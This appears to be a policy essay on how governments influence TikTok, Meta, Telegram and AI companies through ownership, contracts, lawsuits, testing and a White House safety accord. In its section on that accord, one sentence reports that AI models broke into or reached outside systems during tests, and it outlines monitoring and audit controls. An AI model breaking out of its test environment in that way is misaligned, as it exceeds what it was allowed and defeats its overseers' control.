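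ByteDance's stake is just below the 20 percent at which the law treats an app as controlled from China. The license is harder to reconcile with the law, which requires a qualifying sale to end cooperation with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm. But the law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump decided in September 2025 that this one did. The US government took no shares, so any influence officials have over the feed is informal and harder to trace than a seat on the board. Trump said the government would collect a "tremendous fee-plus" for arranging the deal, and Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is his longtime ally.

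### What has changed at TikTok since the sale

The new owners and their formal duties are documented, but there is much less evidence about how the app now behaves. Oracle already carried TikTok's American traffic in 2022, so the storage arrangement has changed little. Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the retrained algorithm or of who can reach American data. Access is a reasonable concern because ByteDance admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained the data of American journalists while trying to find the source of a leak.

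The government has nevertheless relaxed its position. A separate 2022 law bans TikTok from federal devices, but in July 2026 government lawyers concluded that officials could use the app again. Masnick, Bode and Gellis object in *Bytedance stories*, a page of critical commentary, that ByteDance still owns a stake and that users never had to change apps. The lawyers may be right about who now provides the service, but their opinion interprets a statute and is not evidence that the app became more secure.

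Within days of the sale, users complained that videos criticizing Trump and immigration agents would not upload or got no views. The company blamed a power failure at a data center, and California's governor announced a review. A power failure would explain missing views across the whole app, so a test for censorship would have to compare political videos with others posted at the same hours. Without that comparison, neither the charge of censorship nor the company's denial is proven.

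There is more evidence about children. The Justice Department sued TikTok in August 2024, accusing it of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent and of violating a 2019 court order against its predecessor, Musical.ly. In August 2026 TikTok and ByteDance settled for $400 million, which the department called one of the largest recoveries under the children's privacy law (Viviani, 2026, *TikTok, ByteDance reach $400 million settlement with US Justice Dept*). The administration that arranged TikTok's sale thus still obtained a settlement about 70 times the 2019 penalty of $5.7 million.

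The payment terms are odd, however. TikTok owed $300 million at once and the other $100 million when a court canceled the 2019 order, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Settles Children's Privacy Case With US for USD400 Million* (2026). Canceling the order leaves the children's privacy law in force but removes the threat of contempt proceedings for breaking the order, so the government stood to receive a quarter of the money for giving up that threat.

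In September TikTok announced that it would work with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and with Lantern, a program through which technology companies share signals about accounts that endanger children. It also donated $2 million, according to *TikTok commits to expanded child protection initiatives* (Hutchinson, 2026). Researchers can check these promises against exploitation reports over the next few years.

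### Meta changes its rules

Trump had a grievance against Meta, which suspended his accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In a book published in September 2024, he wrote that if Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did anything illegal in that year's election, "he will spend the rest of his life in prison". The Federal Trade Commission was also suing to break up the company, in a case it filed during Trump's first term.

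On January 7, 2025, two weeks before the inauguration, Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking program, in which outside organizations had rated posts since 2016. Community Notes, written by users, would replace it. Meta also loosened its hate-speech rules, for example by letting users call gay and transgender people mentally ill. Its automated systems would look only for illegal and severe violations, and Meta would rely on users to report the rest. Zuckerberg said Meta would work with Trump against foreign governments that were pushing American companies "to censor more". When reporters asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said, "Probably." Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended accounts, with most of the money going to his presidential library.

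The threat came first, then the concession, then the payment, as they would under extortion. But Zuckerberg may have wanted to reduce moderation anyway. In August 2024 he had told Congress that he regretted giving in to the Biden administration's pressure over Covid-19 posts, and moderating less saves money. The benefits to Meta have been mixed. The trade commission took its case to trial in April 2025, and Meta avoided a breakup because a judge ruled for it. However, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies, and federal agencies have adopted Meta's AI models.

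The enforcement condition doesn't apply well here, because the First Amendment stops the US government from ordering a company to remove most hateful or false posts. Meta was dropping precautions it had adopted voluntarily, so nobody had to withhold a penalty.

### Meta's own figures

Meta's best argument for the change is that it had been deleting a lot of harmless speech. In December 2024 it removed millions of posts and comments a day, and 10 to 20 percent of those removals may have been mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta had cut its mistakes in the United States by half by the end of March 2025, and by more than 75 percent by the summer, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

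SMEX, a digital-rights group, objects that a company that removes fewer posts will also make fewer mistakes. Suppose a platform carries 100,000 posts that break the rules. If it removes 80,000 posts and 85 percent of those removals are correct, it makes 12,000 mistakes and leaves 32,000 bad posts up. If it halves its removals to 40,000 and 91 percent are correct, it makes only 3,600 mistakes, 70 percent fewer, but leaves 63,600 bad posts up. The fall in mistakes is real, but a count of mistakes doesn't include the additional bad posts that stay up.

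Meta's accuracy also seems to have improved. In late 2025 it began to publish its precision, the percentage of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram in mid-2026, compared with the 80 to 90 percent implied by the December 2024 estimate. The improvement could be as small as one or two points or as large as more than ten.

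Prevalence stayed level in most categories, but violent and graphic content on Facebook did not.

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (before the new policy) |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and labeling by reviewers |
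| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Second quarter 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in 18 months, from about 7 views in 10,000 to about 20. The January changes should not be blamed for all of the increase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes much of the third-quarter rise to reviewers labeling the samples differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would start to help measure prevalence, so later figures are not strictly comparable. But Meta conceded that violent content rose in the second quarter of 2025 because of its efforts to reduce mistakes.

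Bullying on Facebook also rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. Social Media Today points out that the share of bullying posts Meta finds before anyone reports them has dropped by 20 percent. Hate speech looks stable, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta had rewritten its hate speech rules. Because the new rules are looser, a stable figure could hide an increase.

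Meta said it would keep looking for the worst crimes, and its reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the American missing-children center are consistent with that. They rose from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.6 million in the fourth. The increase could reflect more abuse or better detection, but it does not suggest that Meta neglected the problem.

### Outside measurements

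In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, published the most ambitious outside test. The group used AI models to classify nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives in the six months before and after the change. It found that violent threats had quadrupled.

The total number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). Threats and hate speech therefore rose less as a share of all comments than they did in number.

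| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

Threats and hate became about 1.7 times as common per comment, while the rate of bullying did not change. The rest of the increase came from a larger number of comments. Meta was partly responsible for that too, because it had started recommending political posts more often, but a new president's first months would have brought more comments anyway. The raw total still matters to a legislator who received four times as many threats. The group's open letter to Zuckerberg, *Meta must stop enabling violent threats & abuse*, gives the fourfold figure without mentioning the extra comments.

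The study has other weak points. The AI models agreed with human checkers only about 79 percent of the time. If the researchers gathered all the comments at once, Facebook and its users had more time to delete the older ones, which would exaggerate the rise. The researchers also didn't measure abuse on a platform that kept its old rules, for comparison. Meta questioned the conclusions and said hate speech had stayed stable through 2025. It declined to address the sample comments WIRED sent, and many of them disappeared shortly before publication.

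The remaining outside evidence is weaker. In a 2025 survey by GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy organization, and its partners, 72 percent of respondents saw more hate against protected groups, but people with bad experiences are the most likely to answer such a survey. Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026) reports that the Anti-Defamation League found at least 23 accounts spreading Islamic State and al Qaeda propaganda, but without an earlier count, it is unclear whether the number has changed.

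Based on the two sets of figures, I think the policy raised exposure to violent content and threats, but nobody can yet say by how much.

### The child-safety verdicts of 2026

Friendlier relations with Washington did not protect Meta from state governments. New Mexico had sued in December 2023, accusing Meta of designing products that exposed children to sexual exploitation and of lying about the danger. Federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post, so the state challenged Meta's own design choices and statements. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 a jury found that Meta had hidden what it knew and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience.

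The jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled the platforms a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for young people's mental health and undergo five years of supervised reform, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). Meta must limit minors' time on the apps, block them from sending or receiving nude images, and report to the court twice a year. The judge left strict age verification to the legislature.

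In a separate case, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The trial judge upheld the verdict against Meta and Google, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed.

Meta settled the biggest case in August, during the second week of a trial in Oakland. It will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt comparable protections for young people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The coalition included 51 attorneys general, and courts still had to approve the terms, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta (2026) described the outcome as a partnership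 with the attorneys general to set "a new industry standard".

This partnership has better safeguards than most of the others described so far. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff, except for legally privileged material, and will report to a committee of attorneys general, with public summaries. Courts can enforce or change the terms, most of which last ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Individuals and school districts can still sue Meta, and are doing so. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with another teenager mid-trial in October.

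The money makes the states less dependent on Meta than the tobacco payments made them on cigarette companies. The minimum is about $1.2 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's revenue, so the states need not fear bankrupting it. The extra $5 billion depends on rivals' rules rather than on Meta's sales. That gives the states a reason to press TikTok and YouTube, and it addresses the problem that ruined Smith & Wesson's agreement, since that company's competitors accepted none of the burdens it had taken on.

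New Mexico won a second, much larger case in the fall. A jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, including about privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, a thousand times what it had paid to settle with Trump (Associated Press, in Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). Both New Mexico lawsuits grew out of conduct before the January 2025 changes, so neither measures the effect of those changes. The cases do show that a company can be penalized for its public claims about moderation even where the government cannot legally dictate what it moderates.

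### Golden shares in China

China's government has a formal say in some internet companies through small stakes in their subsidiaries. In April 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licenses for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. The stake came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats, which went to an official from the regulator. State funds took similar stakes in units of Weibo, a social network, and Alibaba, an e-commerce and media group. Like the US government's golden share in US Steel, these stakes give the government control rather than money. ByteDance says the arrangement does not affect its business outside China.

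The purchases came during a crackdown in which Chinese regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The timing suggests that the companies could not refuse to sell board seats, though selling them may also have reassured officials enough to ease the pressure.

The effects of the golden shares are hard to identify because Chinese platforms already censored heavily. In April 2018, three years before the state bought its share, regulators made ByteDance close a popular joke app. ByteDance's founder apologized and promised to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Douyin has protected children more strictly than TikTok since September 2021, when it limited users under 14 to 40 minutes a day. But regulators were demanding similar limits across the industry, including from companies with no state director, so the board seat was probably not the cause.

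### Facebook in India and Vietnam

Governments have gained influence over Facebook without owning shares in it or signing contracts with it. In August 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ankhi Das, Facebook's top policy executive in India, had opposed applying the company's hate-speech rules to T. Raja Singh, a politician from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, and at least three other Hindu nationalists. Singh had said that Rohingya Muslim refugees should be shot. Facebook staff had concluded that he broke the rules and was dangerous, but Das told colleagues that punishing the party's politicians would hurt the company's business in India, where Facebook has the most users.

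Facebook said it enforced its rules without regard to party and that Das's concerns were only one factor. It banned Singh a few weeks after the article, and Das left in October. The case shows a platform sparing officials' allies from its safety rules because the government could damage its market. Nobody has published figures on how much more hate speech Indian users saw as a result.

Vietnam put open pressure on Facebook. In early 2020, state-owned telecom companies took Facebook's local servers offline for about seven weeks, which made the service almost unusable at times. In April, Reuters reported that Facebook had agreed to restrict many more posts that the government considered "anti-state". Facebook said it had done so to keep its service available to millions of Vietnamese people.

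According to Amnesty International, the number of items that Facebook restricted in Vietnam under local law rose from 77 in the second half of 2019 to 834 in the first half of 2020. The Washington Post later reported more than 2,200 for the second half of 2020, just before a Communist Party congress. The government would call these restrictions an improvement in safety. Facebook's concession did not satisfy it for long. In November 2020, officials threatened to shut Facebook down unless it removed still more. Giving in to a threat risks showing the government that threats work.

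### Telegram after an arrest

French prosecutors tried a different approach with Telegram, a messaging app popular with dissidents and criminals. In August 2024 they had its founder and chief executive, Pavel Durov, arrested as part of an investigation into organized crime on the app and Telegram's refusal to cooperate with the authorities, according to SecurityWeek. Durov left custody on bail within days. In September Telegram said it would give police the IP addresses and phone numbers of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. France took no shares in Telegram and bought nothing from it.

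Telegram's disclosures then jumped. It had granted 14 American requests, covering 108 users, in the first nine months of 2024, but it reported 900, covering 2,253 users, for the whole year (404 Media, 2025), so about 98 percent came in the last three months. *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users* (404 Media, 2025) reports that Telegram handed over data on 22,777 users worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, nearly four times as many as in the same quarter of 2024. Researchers combined the data from a Telegram bot that shows each user only their own country's figures.

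The timing makes the arrest the most likely cause, though police may also have sent more requests once they learned that Telegram would answer. More disclosures do not by themselves show that the product became safer. Dataconomy (2025) reports that the security firm KELA found no significant change in cybercrime on Telegram by December 2024, even though several criminal groups had announced that they were leaving. Four months is a short time to judge. The disclosure totals also do not distinguish fraudsters from people whom a government wanted to find for other reasons, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2025) reported the surge as a warning to journalists and their sources.

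Telegram had earlier reached a friendlier bargain with Russia. The country tried to block the app in 2018 and gave up two years later, when its regulator said that Durov had signaled a willingness to help fight extremism and terrorism (Fortune, 2024). Whatever help he gave did not stop criminals from using the app on the scale that led to his arrest in France.

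## AI companies and governments: which arrangements exist now

In 2026 the US government barred one leading AI company from military work, restricted its best models and asked another to hold back a launch. It also bought AI from several leading AI companies, tested their models, discussed owning part of one company and signed a safety accord with six. Some of these arrangements are firmer than others.

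| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | In force, and Anthropic is appealing |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Imposed and lifted in June |
| Use of seven other companies' AI on classified systems | Signed |
| Testing of models before release | Signed, voluntary |
| Framework for government review of new models | Agreed in August, voluntary, text not public |
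| White House accord on AI safety | Signed by six companies, no penalties |
| Government stake in OpenAI | Proposed, no deal announced |
| Public ownership of half of each AI company | A bill in Congress, not law |
| Commerce secretary's warning not to release GPT-5.6 without approval | Reported only |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic began as a favored supplier. American defense and intelligence agencies have used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks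 targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. On January 9, 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write such a clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

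On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to make it supply Claude without limits. The first threat implied that Claude was dangerous, while the second implied that the military could not do without it.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. The formal label followed on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the label, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

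Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and struck them down on August 27. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the government and had given it no chance to respond first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

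On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic under the other law. The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

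Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies, but the Washington ruling keeps Claude out of military systems. Vincent reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

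In this case, Anthropic wanted a safety limit that the government wanted removed. The Pentagon depended heavily on Anthropic, because Claude had been the only AI tool permitted on classified systems. Even so, the Pentagon did not treat the company leniently. It signed up other suppliers, much as the Air Force had helped Lockheed Martin build a second launch pad while Boeing was suspended. The Pentagon expected to replace Claude in about seven months, whereas replacing a fighter jet can take decades.

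The Pentagon's best argument is that the government, not a software supplier, should decide how a war is fought. Few people would disagree, and Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, said that the president and the defense secretary must weigh the competing risks. But a buyer that objects to a supplier's limit can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon went much further by trying to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor's private business, which showed other suppliers that they could lose business by insisting on a limit. Nobody has published evidence on whether the military has used any AI model for the two prohibited purposes, or on how often a model would make mistakes if used for them.

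### Restricted and delayed models

In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models over concerns that they lacked proper safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The order aimed to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic switched off both models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. These were the first American export controls on an AI model rather than hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

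A few days earlier, OpenAI had postponed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Officials wanted it to go first to a small group of government-approved partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, not to release it without permission. Submitting a model for review was officially voluntary, but Anthropic's experience that month had shown what the government could do to a company that displeased it.

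In February the Pentagon punished Anthropic for imposing too many limits, and in June the Commerce Department restricted it for having too few safeguards. The two positions are compatible because the Pentagon was concerned with what American forces could do, while the Commerce Department was concerned with what foreigners could do. Together they suggest that officials care more about who controls a model than about how strict its safeguards are.

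The delays are evidence against the simplest worry about procurement, that a government won't restrain a company it buys from. Officials held back GPT-5.6 while the Pentagon was bringing OpenAI's models onto its classified systems. But neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the test results behind the two delays or the changes that ended them, so the public can't tell whether the delays made the models safer.

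### What the government buys, and on what terms

Four companies won Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each in the summer of 2025. Three of them later joined a larger group cleared for classified work. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google. (SpaceX owns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.)

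| Company | 2025 agreement | Position in 2026 | Earlier change in its limits on military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million | Cleared for classified systems | Removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 |
| Google | Up to $200 million | Cleared for classified systems | Dropped a 2018 pledge against weapons and some surveillance in February 2025 |
| xAI | Up to $200 million | Cleared through SpaceX | None known |
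| Anthropic | Up to $200 million | Excluded by the Pentagon | Made exceptions for the military but kept two limits |

These sums are small relative to the companies' revenue. Spread over two years, $200 million is $100 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of either OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion or the $14 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic said it had reached in February 2026. It is a few hundredths of a percent of the revenue of Google's parent company. Boeing relies far more on government contracts. The estimates leave out sales through other contractors and any classified work, and the $200 million is a ceiling on what the Pentagon might spend.

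Civilian agencies pay even less. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to the federal government for $1. At that price, the purchase matters mainly because staff learn to rely on the tools, which raises D.

A government can have leverage over a company that sells little to it if it can threaten the company's sales to other customers. In its lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least 20 times what the Pentagon agreement could bring in that year. Much of the lost revenue would have come from private companies that also work for the military. The estimate is Anthropic's own, but Lin noted that the government had not rebutted it.

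OpenAI loosened its limits 17 months before it won its 2025 agreement, and Google did so five months before it won its own. The timing fits two explanations. The companies may have been preparing to sell to the military, or they may have changed their minds about defense work, as many technology companies did after Russia invaded Ukraine. The link between looser limits and military sales is more direct in 2026, because Hegseth's memo made a permissive clause a condition of every sale. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal, which it said included safeguards. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei called them "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since his company had just lost the business to OpenAI.

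A poor safety record has not always kept a company from winning government business. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts, and six days later the Pentagon announced an agreement with the company. Officials had presumably prepared the award before the posts, but they went ahead with it.

### OpenAI's offer of a stake

In early June 2026, news outlets reported talks about a government stake in OpenAI, but nobody had settled the details, according to Chen (2026) in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave the company in March. That would exceed the $26.7 billion total of the 30 other federal investments announced by then, a figure given by Patterson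 and Mallaby in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

Altman wants every leading American AI company to give the same percentage stake to a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays every resident a yearly dividend. The stated purpose is to let the public benefit from the wealth that AI creates. OpenAI's contribution alone, $42.6 billion, would come to about $125 for each of about 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5 percent a year, each person would get about $6.

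Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June that would put half the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay a dividend of $1,000 per person each year if the fund paid out about 5 percent of its value annually.

### Shareholder and regulator

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* identifies the main objection, that the government would gain a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. A 5 percent stake would probably change only close decisions, but it would matter more at OpenAI, which loses money and so probably pays little tax on profits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, a 5 percent stake would be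 worth $70 billion, and the government would lose $2.1 billion if a long safety delay cut the valuation by 3 percent.

The people involved make the conflict more serious. Altman reportedly took the idea to Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Lutnick's department runs the office that tests AI models, and he reportedly warned Altman about GPT-5.6. Mallaby, citing a New York Times report, says that after the government bought its share of Intel, Lutnick phoned the heads of other technology companies to urge them to consider Intel's chips. An official who promotes one company in which the government holds shares may find it hard to restrain another.

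Altman first pitched a government stake in early 2025, more than a year before OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, so the idea cannot have begun as a response to the delay. But the offer came only days after the delay, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to win favor. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants to signal to investors that Washington will support OpenAI with contracts.

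Some features of the plan would reduce the conflict. If every company contributed, officials would have less reason to favor OpenAI over its rivals, though they would still have reason to favor the industry over the public. The government would also have some incentive to be careful, because a disaster would hurt the fund. The Alaska model is less reassuring than it sounds, because Alaska's fund invests oil revenue across financial markets and does not have to hold oil company shares. An AI fund could copy it by selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of investments. The conflict would then shrink, as it did for states that sold their future tobacco payments to bondholders.

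Sanders's plan would create a much larger financial interest but would also give the government control. With half the votes, officials could delay a dangerous model from inside the company, without a regulator. The public fund would then bear half the cost of every delay, and the dividend checks would give voters a reason to object. Altman's plan, as reported, would give officials a financial interest but no formal power to make the company more careful.

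No agreement had been announced by early December. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, and no other AI company had publicly agreed to take part. Reuters quoted a source as saying that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake as of early July. Anthropic has, though, supported giving people investment accounts as a way to share AI's gains. A House bill described by Patterson and Mallaby would give the administration a legal framework for the stakes it already holds.

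Chipmakers have gone further than the AI labs. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. The government had restricted these sales because the chips could strengthen China's military. Under the deal, the government would give up $1.5 billion if it blocked $10 billion of sales for security reasons. This is closer to the tobacco settlement than anything the labs have signed, and the money depends on sales that officials are supposed to police. No public evidence shows whether the payments have affected a licensing decision.

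### Pre-release testing and the unpublished framework

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government test their models in 2024, under President Biden. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. The center checks models for dangers such as the ability to help with cyberattacks. Officials did not block releases under these agreements, so the interventions in June were a sharp change.

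That month Trump ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing the most capable models. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia accepted it at the White House on August 4. The administration has not published the text, so the details come from people who attended or were briefed. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes these terms:

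- A company may hand over a closed model, one whose inner parameters it keeps secret, for up to 30 days before release.
- The model should be as close to launch-ready as possible.
- During the review the model stays in a secure environment that logs access, and even the company's own staff may have limited use of it.
- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework.

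The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller labs fear that customers will prefer models that look government-approved. Publishing a test for dangerous cyber skills could help someone evade it, which would justify hiding the test questions but is a weaker reason to hide which companies the rules cover or what happens when a model fails.

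Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would move oversight to a civilian agency and separate it from the Pentagon. The Pentagon is a customer of AI companies and Anthropic's opponent in court.

### The White House accord

On September 29, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Several of them had recently disclosed that their models had broken into or reached outside systems during tests. Under the accord, each company should set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

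1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties or penalties, though its text allows for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

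The White House then set up a task force to follow up, which in October told the companies to report rogue behavior by their models, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Date | What each company should do |
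|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance |

These dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor. They don't cover when the auditor must finish, who may read the report, or what happens if the controls fail. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as Boeing does with its compliance consultant. Meta's settlement with the attorneys general is stronger on each point, because its auditor reports to the states and a court can enforce the terms.

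The task force also has the conflicts of interest that formal separation is meant to prevent. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Emil Michael, who wrote the case against Anthropic, is a vice chair and now helps oversee Anthropic's safety commitments. The group also includes Bessent, who reportedly heard Altman's pitch for a stake (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Nobody has shown that Michael or Bessent has misused his position.

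### State laws and attempts to override them

The rules that carry penalties are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to report such incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires companies to get state approval before releasing a model. A coalition of 42 attorneys general is also investigating OpenAI.

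The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules stay in force unless a court or Congress acts.

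Companies have a legitimate reason to want one national rule, since 50 different reporting systems would cost money and might not prevent harm. But replacing the state laws with the accord would remove the fines and leave only a promise. State officials also have less to lose from strict enforcement than federal officials, because they don't run the Pentagon's classified systems and wouldn't control a federal fund's shares, though California does collect taxes from many of these companies and their staff.

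### France and Mistral

The same mechanisms work in France, where the government likes the company. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's best-known developer of large AI models. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, has owned shares since the company's first funding round. Cédric O, a former digital minister, became an adviser and shareholder. The armed forces ministry has since signed an agreement to use Mistral's models.

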